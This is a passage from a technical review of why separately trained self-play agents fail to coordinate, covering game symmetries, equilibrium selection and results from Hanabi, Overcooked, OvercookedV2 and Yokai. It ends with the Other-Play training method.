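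The agent probably has several ways to act on the same information, so when one is blocked it uses another, and the full effect appears only when many are blocked at once. The agent could not retrain under the new restrictions, so these figures probably overstate what a pair would lose if it could adapt. Even with the joint block, the gap was 14.3 points, two-thirds of the 21.3 points without any blocking.

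## Why does self-play settle on one convention arbitrarily?

All 30 recoloured versions of BAD's hint code work equally well under the rules of Hanabi, yet a training run settles on one. Much simpler games, some with only two possible moves, show how this happens and when it does harm.

### Symmetries and equivariant policies

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues give the exact condition. Write φ for a relabelling that swaps these items around without merging any two of them, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the players' actions a move the game from state s to state s′. Then φ is a symmetry if

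P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

and if the rewards and observations match in the same way. Their example is a robot that has to reach the middle of a room. Swapping left and right, both on the map and in the robot's commands, gives exactly the same task.

Hanabi's five colours have identical sets of cards and follow identical rules, so any relabelling of the colours is a symmetry of the game. There are 5! = 120 such relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. The ranks can't be relabelled this way, because players must play a 1 before a 2 and each colour has three 1s but only one 5.

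A relabelling also turns one policy into another. If a policy plays its newest card after a red hint, then swapping red and blue gives a policy that plays its newest card after a blue hint. A policy is symmetry-equivariant if every symmetry of the game turns it into itself:

φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ

"Play your newest card after any colour hint" passes this test, while "play after red, discard after blue" fails it. An equivariant policy can still treat a red card differently from a blue one when the game state differs between the colours, for example when the red stack is at 3 and the blue stack is empty. Relabelling the colours swaps the stacks too, so the policy then treats blue cards as it treated red ones, and vice versa.

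The number of versions of a code is 120 divided by the number of relabellings that leave it unchanged. BAD's scheme has 120 / 4 = 30 versions, because swapping its two "play" colours leaves it unchanged, as does swapping its two "discard" colours. A code with a different meaning for each colour has 120 versions, and an equivariant policy has one.

Relabelling a code doesn't change its self-play score, because both partners use the relabelled code, so J(φ(π), φ(π)) = J(π, π). But the cross-play score J(π, φ(π)), where only one partner uses the relabelled code, can be far lower.

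Training gives no version an advantage either. Forkel and colleagues prove that relabelling a policy also relabels its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise its score fastest. So if a run with one set of starting values ends in policy π, a run with the relabelled starting values ends in φ(π). A program that draws its starting values in the same way for every colour is equally likely to begin from either set, and so to end in either policy. The proof covers exact gradients and policies stored as lookup tables, but the argument should carry over to ordinary neural networks. If two runs both learned some version of BAD's scheme, they would therefore have a 1-in-30 chance of learning the same one.

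### The lever game

Hu and colleagues' lever game reduces the problem to a single choice. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they both get its reward. Otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

A self-play agent learns to pull one of the nine levers and earns 1.0 with its own copy. An agent from another run has probably learned to pull a different lever. Pairs from separate runs choose the same lever one time in nine, so their average score is about 0.11. When Hu and colleagues trained self-play agents on this game, the agents reached 1.0 in training but failed with separately trained partners.

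Strangers could have agreed on the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with a unique payoff. Two players who both reason this way score 0.9 every time, about eight times what two self-play agents from different runs score on average. Other-Play finds this lever, but a method that maximises the self-play score would not choose it, since agreeing on any of the other nine gives a higher score.

The odd lever could pay far less and still be the best choice for strangers. *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) analyses a similar game from economics. In its two-player form, each player picks one of four objects. If both pick the same object, each player receives $12 for any of three objects and $x for the fourth. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics imagine each player asking a different consultant for advice. A consultant who calls the objects A, B, C and D can't recommend A,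 because the other consultant may have used that letter for a different object.

The consultants can therefore recommend either the odd object or a random choice among the other three. Random choices match one time in three and earn $4 on average, so the odd object is better advice whenever x is above 4. By the same reasoning, strangers in the lever game should pull the odd lever as long as its reward is above 1/9.

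A learning program could still end up on the 0.9 lever by accident. If both copies already pull it most of the time, neither gains by switching alone. If the other nine levers start out equally likely, a short calculation shows that gradient learning with a shared policy settles on the 0.9 lever when that lever starts over 11% more likely than each of the others (the ratio is 1/0.9). The training scores of 1.0 suggest that Hu and colleagues' runs did not start with such a bias.

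### Why a tiny lean decides the outcome

With two levers that both pay 1, the whole process fits into a few lines of algebra. Let p be the probability of pulling the left lever. In self-play both copies share the same p, so the expected score is the chance that both pull left plus the chance that both pull right:

J(p) = p² + (1 − p)²

The score J is 0.5 at p = 1/2, 0.52 at p = 0.6, 0.82 at p = 0.9, and 1 at p = 0 or p = 1. Its slope, 4p − 2, is zero at p = 1/2, and its second derivative is positive (4). The even-handed policy is therefore the worst one the two copies can share, and moving p in either direction raises the score.

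Learning programs usually adjust p indirectly, through a number θ that can take any value:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Here θ = 0 corresponds to p = 1/2, and a positive θ means a lean to the left. If training follows the gradient exactly, θ changes at the rate

dθ/dt = (4p − 2) · p(1 − p)

Close to zero, p is about 1/2 + θ/4. The first factor is then about θ and the second about 1/4, which gives

dθ/dt ≈ θ/4, and so θ(t) ≈ θ(0) · e^(t/4)

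If θ starts above zero, it rises until both copies always pull left, and if it starts below zero, it falls until both always pull right. Its starting distance from zero affects only how long this takes. If θ starts at 0.01, where p is 50.25%, it takes about 16 units of time to reach 0.5, where p is 62%. If it starts 100 times closer to zero, it takes about 34 units.

The sign of one random starting value determines which convention a run learns. If that value is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all runs will learn "left" and half will learn "right". Every agent scores 1 with its own copy, but pairs from different runs average 0.5.

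Starting θ at exactly zero wouldn't prevent this in practice. The exact gradient is zero there, but real programs estimate the gradient from games they have played. Suppose the program uses a simple rule that makes rewarded moves more likely. In the first game, there is a 1/4 chance that both copies pull left, in which case the reward makes left more likely next time. There is the same chance that both pull right, which has the opposite effect. A mismatch earns no reward, so θ stays the same. The shifts toward left and right cancel out on average, but the first successful game still moves θ away from zero, and the lean then tends to grow.

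The two players don't need to share a policy for this to happen. If one pulls left or right with equal probability, the other scores 0.5 on average whatever it does. But once the first player pulls left 60% of the time, the second scores an average of 0.6 by pulling left and 0.4 by pulling right. The second player learns to pull left more often too, which reinforces the first player's preference for left.

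### Stable and unstable symmetry

Some symmetric policies are stable and others are not. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with two self-driving taxis, each of which can drive a group home or to work. In one version, each group is large enough to need both taxis, so the team earns 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. This is the two-lever game again, and a fair coin toss gives the lowest score of any policy the taxis could share.

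In another version, each group needs only one taxi. The team earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same place. If both taxis must follow the same policy, the coin toss is now best, averaging 1.5, because leaning towards either destination makes them more likely to go to the same place. Sharing a policy therefore leads to a lean when the copies gain by doing the same thing, and prevents one when they gain by doing different things.

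Emmons and colleagues prove two general results about such teams. The first applies when interchangeable players share a strategy and could not improve the team's score by making any small change to it together. The strategy is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, however large the change.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one player could help the team by switching to some action, and all the interchangeable players shift a tiny amount of probability to that action. If this changes anyone's move, it almost always changes only one player's, which by assumption helps the team. This contradicts the assumption that the shared strategy could not be improved.

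The second theorem concerns small changes that players make together but in different ways. Except in games with certain kinds of ties, a shared strategy that is the best among similar ones withstands such changes only if it involves no randomness. The taxis' coin toss is random, so it does not withstand them. If one taxi starts going to work 60% of the time, the other earns 1.6 by going home and 1.4 by going to work, so it stops tossing the coin and goes home.

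Once both players always pull the left lever, no small change to either or both of their policies raises the score. To reach the equally good convention of pulling the right lever, they would have to pass through worse policies. This helps explain why a training run keeps the convention it finds first.

Emmons and colleagues also searched for the best shared strategies in computer-generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best shared strategy they found involved randomness, and so was unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. When they built the games so that the highest payoffs always came from everyone choosing the same action, the best shared strategy they found never involved randomness.

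These results apply only partly to Hanabi. Emmons and colleagues study symmetries that swap players, whereas Hanabi's colour symmetries rename cards and hints. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their results extend to renamed actions. Their theorems also describe where learning can settle, but do not predict which of several equally good conventions a run will reach.

### When a private code is costly

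In the two-lever game, conventions don't lower the average score of separately trained agents, because two strangers choosing levers by coin toss would also average 0.5. A convention does harm when the agents give up a safer option for it. In the Cat and Dog game, which Hu and colleagues introduced in their work on off-belief learning, the safer option is for Alice to accept a lower reward and show Bob the animal instead of signalling with the light.

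Forkel and colleagues deduct 3 points instead of 5 when Alice does this, so the team ends up with 7 if the guess is correct. Bailing out earns 1 point.

Swapping cat and dog throughout the game turns one light code into the other, and Forkel and colleagues write out this symmetry in full. Swapping "on" and "off" has the same effect. Under an equivariant policy, Alice must therefore turn the light on equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from the light. The best equivariant policy is for Alice to reveal the animal and Bob to name it.

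If half of all self-play runs learn each code, the scores of 10 for matching codes and −10 for opposite ones average out to 0 between strangers:

| What both agents do | Score with own copy | Average score with a stranger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use a light code learned in self-play | 10 | 0 |
| Reveal the animal | 7 | 7 |
| Bail out | 1 | 1 |

The light code scores highest of the three options in self-play but lowest with strangers. If q is the chance that a partner shares Alice's code, signalling earns 20q − 10 points on average. This beats revealing only if q is above 85%, and bailing out only if q is above 55%. In self-play q is always 100%, because the partner is a copy, but among strangers it is 50%. Mismatches never happen in training, so the penalty for them never reduces signalling's three-point lead over revealing.

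A code can grow out of a chance imbalance. Suppose early in training Alice happens to signal "on" for 60% of cats and 40% of dogs, and "off" otherwise. When Bob sees "on", the animal is a cat 60% of the time, so guessing "cat" earns 2 points on average and guessing "dog" loses 2. Bob learns to guess "cat" more often after "on". Alice then scores more by signaling "on" when she sees a cat, so she does it more often, and the signal becomes more reliable. A smaller imbalance might disappear, because Bob scores more by bailing out when the signal is right less than 55% of the time.

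Agents can also drift away from a safe option they have already found. Forkel and colleagues describe a small game with three actions. The team earns 2 if both players choose the first action or both choose the second, and loses 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third action, the team earns 1. When both players always choose the third action, neither can gain by changing alone.

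If both players move 10% of their choices to the first action, at least one of them still chooses the third in 99% of games. In the remaining 1% they both choose the first and earn 2, so the average rises to 1.01. Moving 10% to the second action instead has the same effect. If they split the 10% evenly between the first two actions, they match in only half of the games where neither chooses the third, and the average falls to 0.99. Players can therefore score higher only by favouring one of the two actions, and nothing in the game makes one better than the other. Forkel and colleagues found that agents broke this symmetry in training unless the entropy coefficient was high.

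### Choosing between equilibria

Both light codes in Cat and Dog are Nash equilibria, and so is any outcome in the lever game where both players choose the same lever. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection problem" for the question of which equilibrium players should choose. The problem matters much less in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the players can use optimal strategies from different equilibria without changing the result.

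Harsanyi and Selten give the best-known general answer in their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. They propose rational criteria that pick out exactly one equilibrium in any game where the players cannot make binding agreements. Treutlein and colleagues point out that this solution does not depend on how anyone labels the game.

In the two-lever game, this property alone rules out recommending either lever, because swapping the labels would switch the recommendation to the other one. The only equilibrium the theory can recommend is the coin toss. Each self-play run instead moves away from the coin toss and settles on one lever. Harsanyi and Selten describe what ideally rational players should choose, which need not be where a learning program ends up. Treutlein and colleagues add that computing Harsanyi and Selten's solution would be infeasible for large games.

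In other games, ignoring labels leaves several equilibria. In Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's game with four objects, one of them odd, both players can choose the odd object, choose at random among the other three, or choose among all four with particular probabilities. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that treats interchangeable strategies alike. When there are several, the players need to share a further rule for choosing among them, such as taking the one with the highest payoff for everyone. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call this rule a meta-norm and assume that the players share one, without explaining where it comes from.

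More information can make the choice harder. If four objects each pay $12 but one has a different shape, strangers can agree on that one even if they have never seen its shape before. If two objects have one shape and two have another, the strangers also need to know which shape usually comes first. Each new distinction adds possible equilibria without removing any, so the players still need a shared rule for choosing among them.

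### Agreeing on a convention during play

Players who meet repeatedly can also break a symmetry by referring to earlier play. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) works out optimal strategies for certain repeated coordination games. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) explains how these strategies work when the players have no common names for the actions.

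With three equally good actions, each player first chooses at random. If they match, which happens one time in three, they repeat the action. If they don't, both choose the action that neither has just used. Either way, they match from the second round onwards. No other strategy does as well without shared labels, so two players who look for the best strategy will find the same one.

Coordinating is harder with two actions than with three, because a mismatch uses both and leaves no unused action to single out. The players have to keep tossing coins until they match, which takes two rounds on average. Goyal and Janssen object that even then the players have two equally good ways to continue, since they could both repeat the successful action or both switch back and forth. If one repeats while the other switches, they mismatch again. Most people would expect a partner to repeat, but that expectation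 is itself a convention. Goyal and Janssen show that the same problem arises with four actions and with six or more.

In Cat and Dog, players who agree to follow precedent could establish a code by trying one. Hayler and colleagues note that strangers can't settle on a code in a single round, and they also use a ten-round version. With the payoffs in the table, two strangers who pick codes at random average 0 points in the first round. If they then see which animal it was, they can keep using the same signal for it and score 10 in every later round. They average 90 points over ten rounds, compared with 70 for revealing the animal every time. Trying a code scores higher on average in games of four or more rounds.

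A game of Hanabi lasts many turns, so partners could in principle work out some of each other's conventions as they play. Ordinary self-play gives agents little reason to learn to do this, because the partner in every training game already uses the same conventions.

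## Does the same failure occur in other games?

In two-player zero-sum games such as chess, separately trained agents can't be incompatible in this way if training has reached an equilibrium. Even if two runs reach different equilibria, when a player from one run faces an opponent from the other, neither does worse than in training.

The proof takes only a few lines. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. The second player gets −u(x, y), so the first wants u to be high and the second wants it to be low. Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be the two equilibria. Then

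u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′)

The first inequality holds because x is a best reply to y. The second holds because y′ is a best reply to x′, so no other strategy brings u(x′, ·) any lower. Exchanging the two equilibria gives

u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

The two lines imply that all four payoffs equal the same value, v. Since y is a best reply to x, no opponent can push the payoff of x below v. Similarly, nobody can get more than v against y′. So (x, y′) is also an equilibrium.

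In a cooperative game, both players want u to be high, so a best reply y′ maximizes u(x′, ·). This reverses the second inequality, and the proof no longer holds. In the two-lever game, for example, a player that learned to pull left in one run and a player that learned to pull right in another score 0 together.

### Games with three or more players

The guarantee also fails when a third player joins, even if the total payoff is fixed. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives the example of Offense-Defense, a game in which players 1 and 2 each attack either the other or player 0, who can defend or relax. A successful attack takes β points from the victim. An attack on player 0 succeeds if player 0 relaxes, and an attack on player 1 or 2 succeeds if that player is attacking player 0.

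Suppose self-play ends with players 1 and 2 attacking each other while player 0 relaxes. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, because an attacker who turned on player 0 would win β from player 0 but lose β to the other attacker. But if player 0 meets two new opponents who both attack it, it loses 2β.

MacQueen and Wright call this possible loss the vulnerability of a strategy. For player i, it is the payoff in training minus the lowest payoff that a given set of new opponents could cause:

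Vul = uᵢ(strategies from training) − min uᵢ(own strategy, new opponents' strategies)

MacQueen and Wright prove that the vulnerability is small if the game closely resembles a collection of separate two-player contests. In a polymatrix game, each player chooses one strategy, uses it against every other player in a separate two-player game, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The game is constant-sum if the total payoff is fixed. MacQueen and Wright also assume, without loss of generality, that the total is fixed within each two-player game.

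The bound depends on two numbers. The first, δ, is the largest difference between any player's payoff in the real game and in a constant-sum polymatrix game that approximates it. The second, γ, is the most that a player could gain by changing strategy in any one of the two-player games. With n players,

Vul ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

In a two-player game with a fixed total, a new opponent can lower a player's payoff by at most what that opponent could gain by changing strategy, which is at most γ. With n − 1 opponents, these losses add up to at most (n − 1)γ. The approximation error can add δ for the payoff in training and another δ for the payoff with new opponents, so the full bound is (n − 1)γ + 2δ. Offense-Defense has three players, δ is zero and γ is β, so the bound is 2β, which is exactly the amount player 0 loses.

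A second version of the bound considers only strategies that self-play might learn, which can make it much tighter. In a poker-like game called Bad Card, for example, the payoffs don't split into two-player contests if players may fold good cards. But folding a good card never helps, so learning programs soon stop doing it, and the payoffs from the remaining strategies split exactly.

MacQueen and Wright tested this version on a three-player form of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. They used CFR+, a self-play method that gradually reduces each player's regret about past choices. In each of 30 experiments, they trained 30 sets of strategies from different random starts. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. The worst losses when strategies from different runs played together averaged about two-fifths of the bound.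 They conjecture that multiplayer Texas hold 'em has a similar structure, which would explain why self-play programs have beaten professionals at it, but the game is too large for them to check directly.

They then tried a cooperative game, Tiny Hanabi, also with three players. The first player is randomly dealt hand A or hand B, which the others can't see, and sends one of two signals. The other two then each choose action a or b. Everyone gets 1 point if both choose the action that matches the hand, and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either hand.

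Of 30 separate self-play runs of CFR, the method from which CFR+ derives, some learned one code and some the other. In the worst combination of players from different runs, the loss was about 1 point, the most they could lose, and the bound was also about 1. The closest constant-sum polymatrix game that MacQueen and Wright's program found gave every outcome a payoff of 0.5. No player can gain anything in such a game, so γ was about 0. Every payoff in the real game is 0 or 1, so δ was 0.5.

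The loss of 1 point is the worst case. If half the runs learned each code, three players from three different runs would all share a code a quarter of the time, so they would average 0.25. Players who ignored the signal and always chose action a would average 0.5.

### Overcooked and unfamiliar states

Cross-play suffers much less in some cooperative games than in Hanabi, and in others researchers disagree about why it fails. The main disputed case is Overcooked, which is based on a video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put ingredients in a pot, collect the soup on a plate and deliver it, earning 20 points per delivery. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has hidden information to pass on.

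Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced this test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They paired self-play agents with a simple model trained to imitate human players. The agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues concluded that self-play can produce ways of working together that people don't understand and that don't account for how people play.

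The human model was an imperfect substitute for people. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found that such models covered only part of the range of human play in how the two cooks divided the deliveries and the onions they put in the pot. People also differ from self-play agents in many ways besides their conventions, so a poor score with a person could have several causes.

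Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that agents in Overcooked usually fail in cross-play because they encounter unfamiliar states. In self-play, an agent sees only the states that it and its copy produce. A partner who takes a slightly different route, or arrives a moment later, can leave the agent in a situation it never learned to handle. The agent may then fail even though the two partners' plans are compatible.

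Gessler and colleagues saw signs of this when they played with agents from Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration. In the simplest kitchen, when the human player did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again. A missing agreement about who does what can't easily explain this, because either cook can do the whole job alone in that kitchen.

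They also built a toy version of the problem, the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, and Bob sees one of 2N light bulbs come on and guesses the animal. If Alice presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. So an even-numbered bulb means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb means a dog, whichever button she presses.

In self-play, Alice may settle on button 3, so Bob learns to respond only to bulbs 6 and 7. If he meets an Alice who presses button 5, he sees bulb 10 or 11 and hasn't learned how to respond. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately, and the agents played well with their own partners but failed with the others. A Bob who had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

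Each Alice's favourite button is arbitrary, like a colour code in Hanabi. A single Bob can understand every button, but no Bob can understand both light codes in Cat and Dog, because they give "on" opposite meanings. Arbitrary choices can therefore cause a cross-play failure even when they are compatible.

### Training from strangers' kitchens

To test this explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues changed the starting states of training games. They paired ten agents in every combination and saved every tenth state of those games. Each agent then trained with a copy of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers repeated this process ten times, keeping total training the same as in ordinary self-play. The agents therefore saw many situations that strangers produce without ever training with a stranger.

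| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Wider starting states: self-play | Wider starting states: cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

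In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents work about as well with strangers as with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues think this is because there are few good ways to play there. In the other three, the wider starting states raise cross-play scores by 55 to 102 points. Some pairs in Forced Coordination averaged less than one delivery with ordinary training, but no pair fails completely with the wider starting states.

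This is strong evidence that unfamiliar states cause much of the loss, but the gap is "almost entirely closed" only in Forced Coordination. Gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remain. Differences in skill may explain part of the gap in Coordination Ring, where some agents discovered a faster way to work and scored around 300. The reported average and spread would fit half the agents scoring 225 with their copies and half scoring 313. If each mixed pair then did only as well as its weaker member, the gap would be about 24 points, leaving the other 47 unexplained.

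The shared pool of saved states could also have made the agents more alike. For example, if two cooks are going clockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen in most saved states, an agent that starts from them may learn to keep going clockwise. Gessler and colleagues say their procedure prevents shared conventions from forming because different agents never train together. But all the agents learn from the same saved states, so some of the improvement might come from shared conventions rather than better preparation.

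### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues then designed new kitchens in which preparation alone should not be enough. In OvercookedV2, the cooks see only nearby squares, and an indicator that only one of them may be able to see shows which soup to make. The correct soup earns 20 points, and a wrong one can cost 20. The kitchens come in three types, each with a simpler and a more complex layout:

- In the demonstration kitchens, the informed cook can show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.
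- In the paid-button kitchens, the informed cook can pay to reveal the recipe, much as Alice can pay to show Bob the animal in Cat and Dog.
- In the feedback kitchens, the cooks have no such button, but they find out after each delivery whether the soup was correct, and could use this to agree on signals during the game.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods: ordinary self-play, the wider starting states, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play. For Other-Play, they randomly swapped the recipe ingredients. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to work with a set of self-play agents and their earlier versions. Each cell below gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score.

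| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Wider starting states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |
| Paid button, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Paid button, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Feedback, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
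| Feedback, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |

The wider range of starting states helps most in the simple demonstration kitchen, where it raises the cross-play score from 36 to 112 and closes more than half of the gap. The informed cook has to put the right ingredients in the pot anyway, so a partner can learn the recipe by watching, without any private code. The partner mainly needs to recognise what is happening in an unfamiliar kitchen. But the score in the wide demonstration kitchen rises only from 40 to 60, so this explanation must be incomplete.

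In the simple paid-button kitchen, the same change in training raises the cross-play score from −55 to −17, and the agents still score 156 with their copies. This rise could be due to chance, since the standard deviations are 124 and 115 and there are only ten agents. In the wide feedback kitchen, the gap between the self-play and cross-play scores shrinks by a third, but mostly because the self-play score falls from 194 to 137.

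Fictitious Co-Play gives the best cross-play scores in the paid-button and feedback kitchens and the worst in the demonstration kitchens. Its self-play scores are low everywhere, and Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger set of training partners might help. None of the four methods comes close to the self-play level in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues have since tested coding agents, which use a language model to write their policies as programs, and these scored far higher in all six kitchens.

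The negative scores are also evidence about the cause. A pair that simply stopped working would score zero. In the feedback kitchens, where there is no button that deducts points, an average of −81 means that the cooks could still make and deliver soup, but delivered about four more wrong soups than right ones per game.

Recordings of the games fit this explanation. Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents signal by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. When such agents played with partners they hadn't trained with, some kept delivering the wrong soup, as they would if they had misread a signal. Others stopped completely, perhaps because they didn't recognise the situation or were waiting for a signal that never came.

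The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the loss caused by conventions from the loss caused by unfamiliar states. An agent that starts a game in a stranger's kitchen sees where the stranger left things, but it then plays with a copy of itself. It never learns how a stranger behaves over several turns, and that history matters in a game with hidden recipes. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from unfamiliar behaviour. But agents that have practised in strangers' kitchens and still deliver the wrong soup probably disagree about what the signals mean.

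### Yokai

The card game Yokai combines private knowledge with a risky decision about when to stop. Players must sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. The full game has 16 cards in four colours, but most experiments use nine cards in three colours. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up.

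Hint cards show one or more colours, and players put them on other cards to suggest those cards' colours. Unlike in Hanabi, a hint can be ambiguous or false. Nobody can look at or move a card once it has a hint on it, so one badly placed hint can make the game impossible to win.

The game normally ends when the players have used all the hint cards, but a player can end it at the start of any turn. If the cards of every colour are together, the team scores

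5 × hints still face down + 2 × hints turned over but not placed + correct hints − incorrect hints

The two-player, nine-card game has four hint cards. A team that places all four correctly scores only 4. A team that stops with two hints face down (10 points), one turned over (2) and one placed correctly (1) scores 13. But if any colour is still split up when the game ends, the team scores nothing, and the version for learning agents also deducts a few points.

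To stop early, players must infer the colours of cards they haven't seen. If you know that one card is blue, and your partner looks at it and one other card, then moves the two together, you can infer that the second card is blue too. An agent trained in self-play may also have less obvious habits, such as always collecting blue cards in the same part of the table. Its copy can then infer a card's colour from where the card ends up, but an agent from another run may infer a different colour or none.

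Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, trained twelve agents on the nine-card game with IPPO, the standard method that Forkel and colleagues used in Hanabi. They gave the agents a memory aid that kept showing each agent the colours of cards it had already seen, so forgetting would not affect the results.

| Two players, nine cards | Self-play | Cross-play |
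|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Games ended early | 89% | 35% |
| Games won by ending early | 89% | 18% |
| Share of early endings that were correct | 92% | 50% |

With unfamiliar partners, the agents stop early much less often, and when they do, they are wrong half the time. So they become more cautious and also misjudge what they know about the cards. With three players, the average falls from 7.8 in self-play to 0.2 in cross-play. For comparison, five people who played 25 two-player games without the memory aid averaged 5.7, but the sample is too small for more than a rough estimate.

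Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that the game's general difficulty can't explain the gap, because if it did, the agents would also do badly with copies of themselves. This is convincing for the two- and three-player games with nine cards. But self-play agents average only 0.5 in the four-player game and 0.0 in the 16-card game, which is too low to tell whether their conventions match.

However, high self-play scores don't rule out unfamiliar states. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried to read the colour of each card from the agents' internal memory, using simple classifiers trained on self-play games. The classifiers were less accurate when the agents played with partners they hadn't trained with. The agents may have drawn the wrong conclusions from their partners' moves, but an unfamiliar game could also have changed how the memory stores colours, making the classifiers less accurate.

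Raising the entropy coefficient solves the problem in Hanabi but not in Yokai. Forkel and colleagues found that the gap between self-play and cross-play in Yokai closes only once the agents can no longer learn to play well.

### How to tell the causes apart

The simplest check for incompetence is the self-play score. In their Yokai experiments, Wolski and colleagues trained agents with 22 versions of their program and discarded 11 whose agents averaged less than 5 points with their own copies. This removes agents that can't play, but those that pass may still differ in skill.

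A stricter check is to pair an agent with a relabelled copy of itself. In Hanabi, one copy would see the real colours and the other would see them swapped. Both players are equally skilled, so a large drop in score can't be due to a weak partner, but it could still be due to unfamiliar states. If Alice and Bob have trained with button 3 in the Button Game, relabelling Alice's buttons makes Bob fail because it puts him in a state he didn't see in training.

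To test whether unfamiliar states cause the failure, a researcher could let two separately trained agents play for a while, then replace one with a copy of the other and let the two copies finish the game. If the copies recover, the agent could handle the state, and the failure probably came from the original partner's later moves. If the copies also fail, the state is at least part of the problem.

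This test needs a comparison with another capable pair that continues from the same point, because some positions, such as a Hanabi game with one life left, are hard for any team. Agents with memory also make the result harder to interpret, since they retain information from their turns with the stranger.

Another test is to train one new partner with all the agents. If it plays well with every agent from the first move, their habits don't conflict, as with the Bob who learned to read every button. In a one-round game of Cat and Dog, this is impossible if half the agents use one light code and half use the other. In a longer game, the new partner may do well by working out which agent it is playing with, so its first few moves are more informative than its final score.

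The most direct evidence of a convention clash is a situation that both agents often meet in self-play but respond to differently. Response tables like those Hu and colleagues made for their SAD agents can reveal such cases. If both agents regularly see a hint in self-play and each has a clear reply to it, unfamiliarity with the hint can't explain why their replies differ, so the difference points to a clash.

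## Are the symmetries of the game the whole cause?

Clashing colour codes cause much of the collapse in Hanabi, but not all of it. The main evidence comes from Other-Play, a training method that Hu and colleagues designed to stop agents from learning such codes. If the codes were the only problem, separately trained Other-Play agents would score as well with each other as with their own copies. In the first test, they scored more than 8 points lower with each other.

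### How Other-Play works

Self-play looks for the policy that scores highest with its own copy, and Other-Play looks for the policy that scores highest with a randomly relabelled copy. Write π₁ and π₂ for the two players' parts of a policy π, and Φ for the set of the game's symmetries. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises

J_OP(π) = the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ

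In the Hanabi experiments, Φ contains the 120 relabellings of the five colours. A training game goes as follows:

1. The program draws one of the 120 relabellings at random for each player.
2. It translates everything a player sees, including the cards, stacks and hints, into that player's colours.
3. The player chooses a move. If it is a colour hint, the program translates the colour back before carrying it out.
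4. The game continues with the same two relabellings until it ends, and the network learns from the game as each player saw it.

Suppose two copies used BAD's code in such a game, with two colours for "play", two for "discard" and one as a warning. A hint that the first player meant as "play" would reach the second in a random colour. The second player would read it as "play" two times in five, as "discard" two times in five and as a warning one time in five. The code would be useless, so the agents would have no reason to learn it. "Play your newest card after any colour hint" would still work, because its meaning doesn't depend on which colour the second player sees.

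The formula relabels only one player's policy, but the training program relabels both. Hu and colleagues prove that this makes no difference. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes the score, so for any symmetry ψ

J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = J(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂)))

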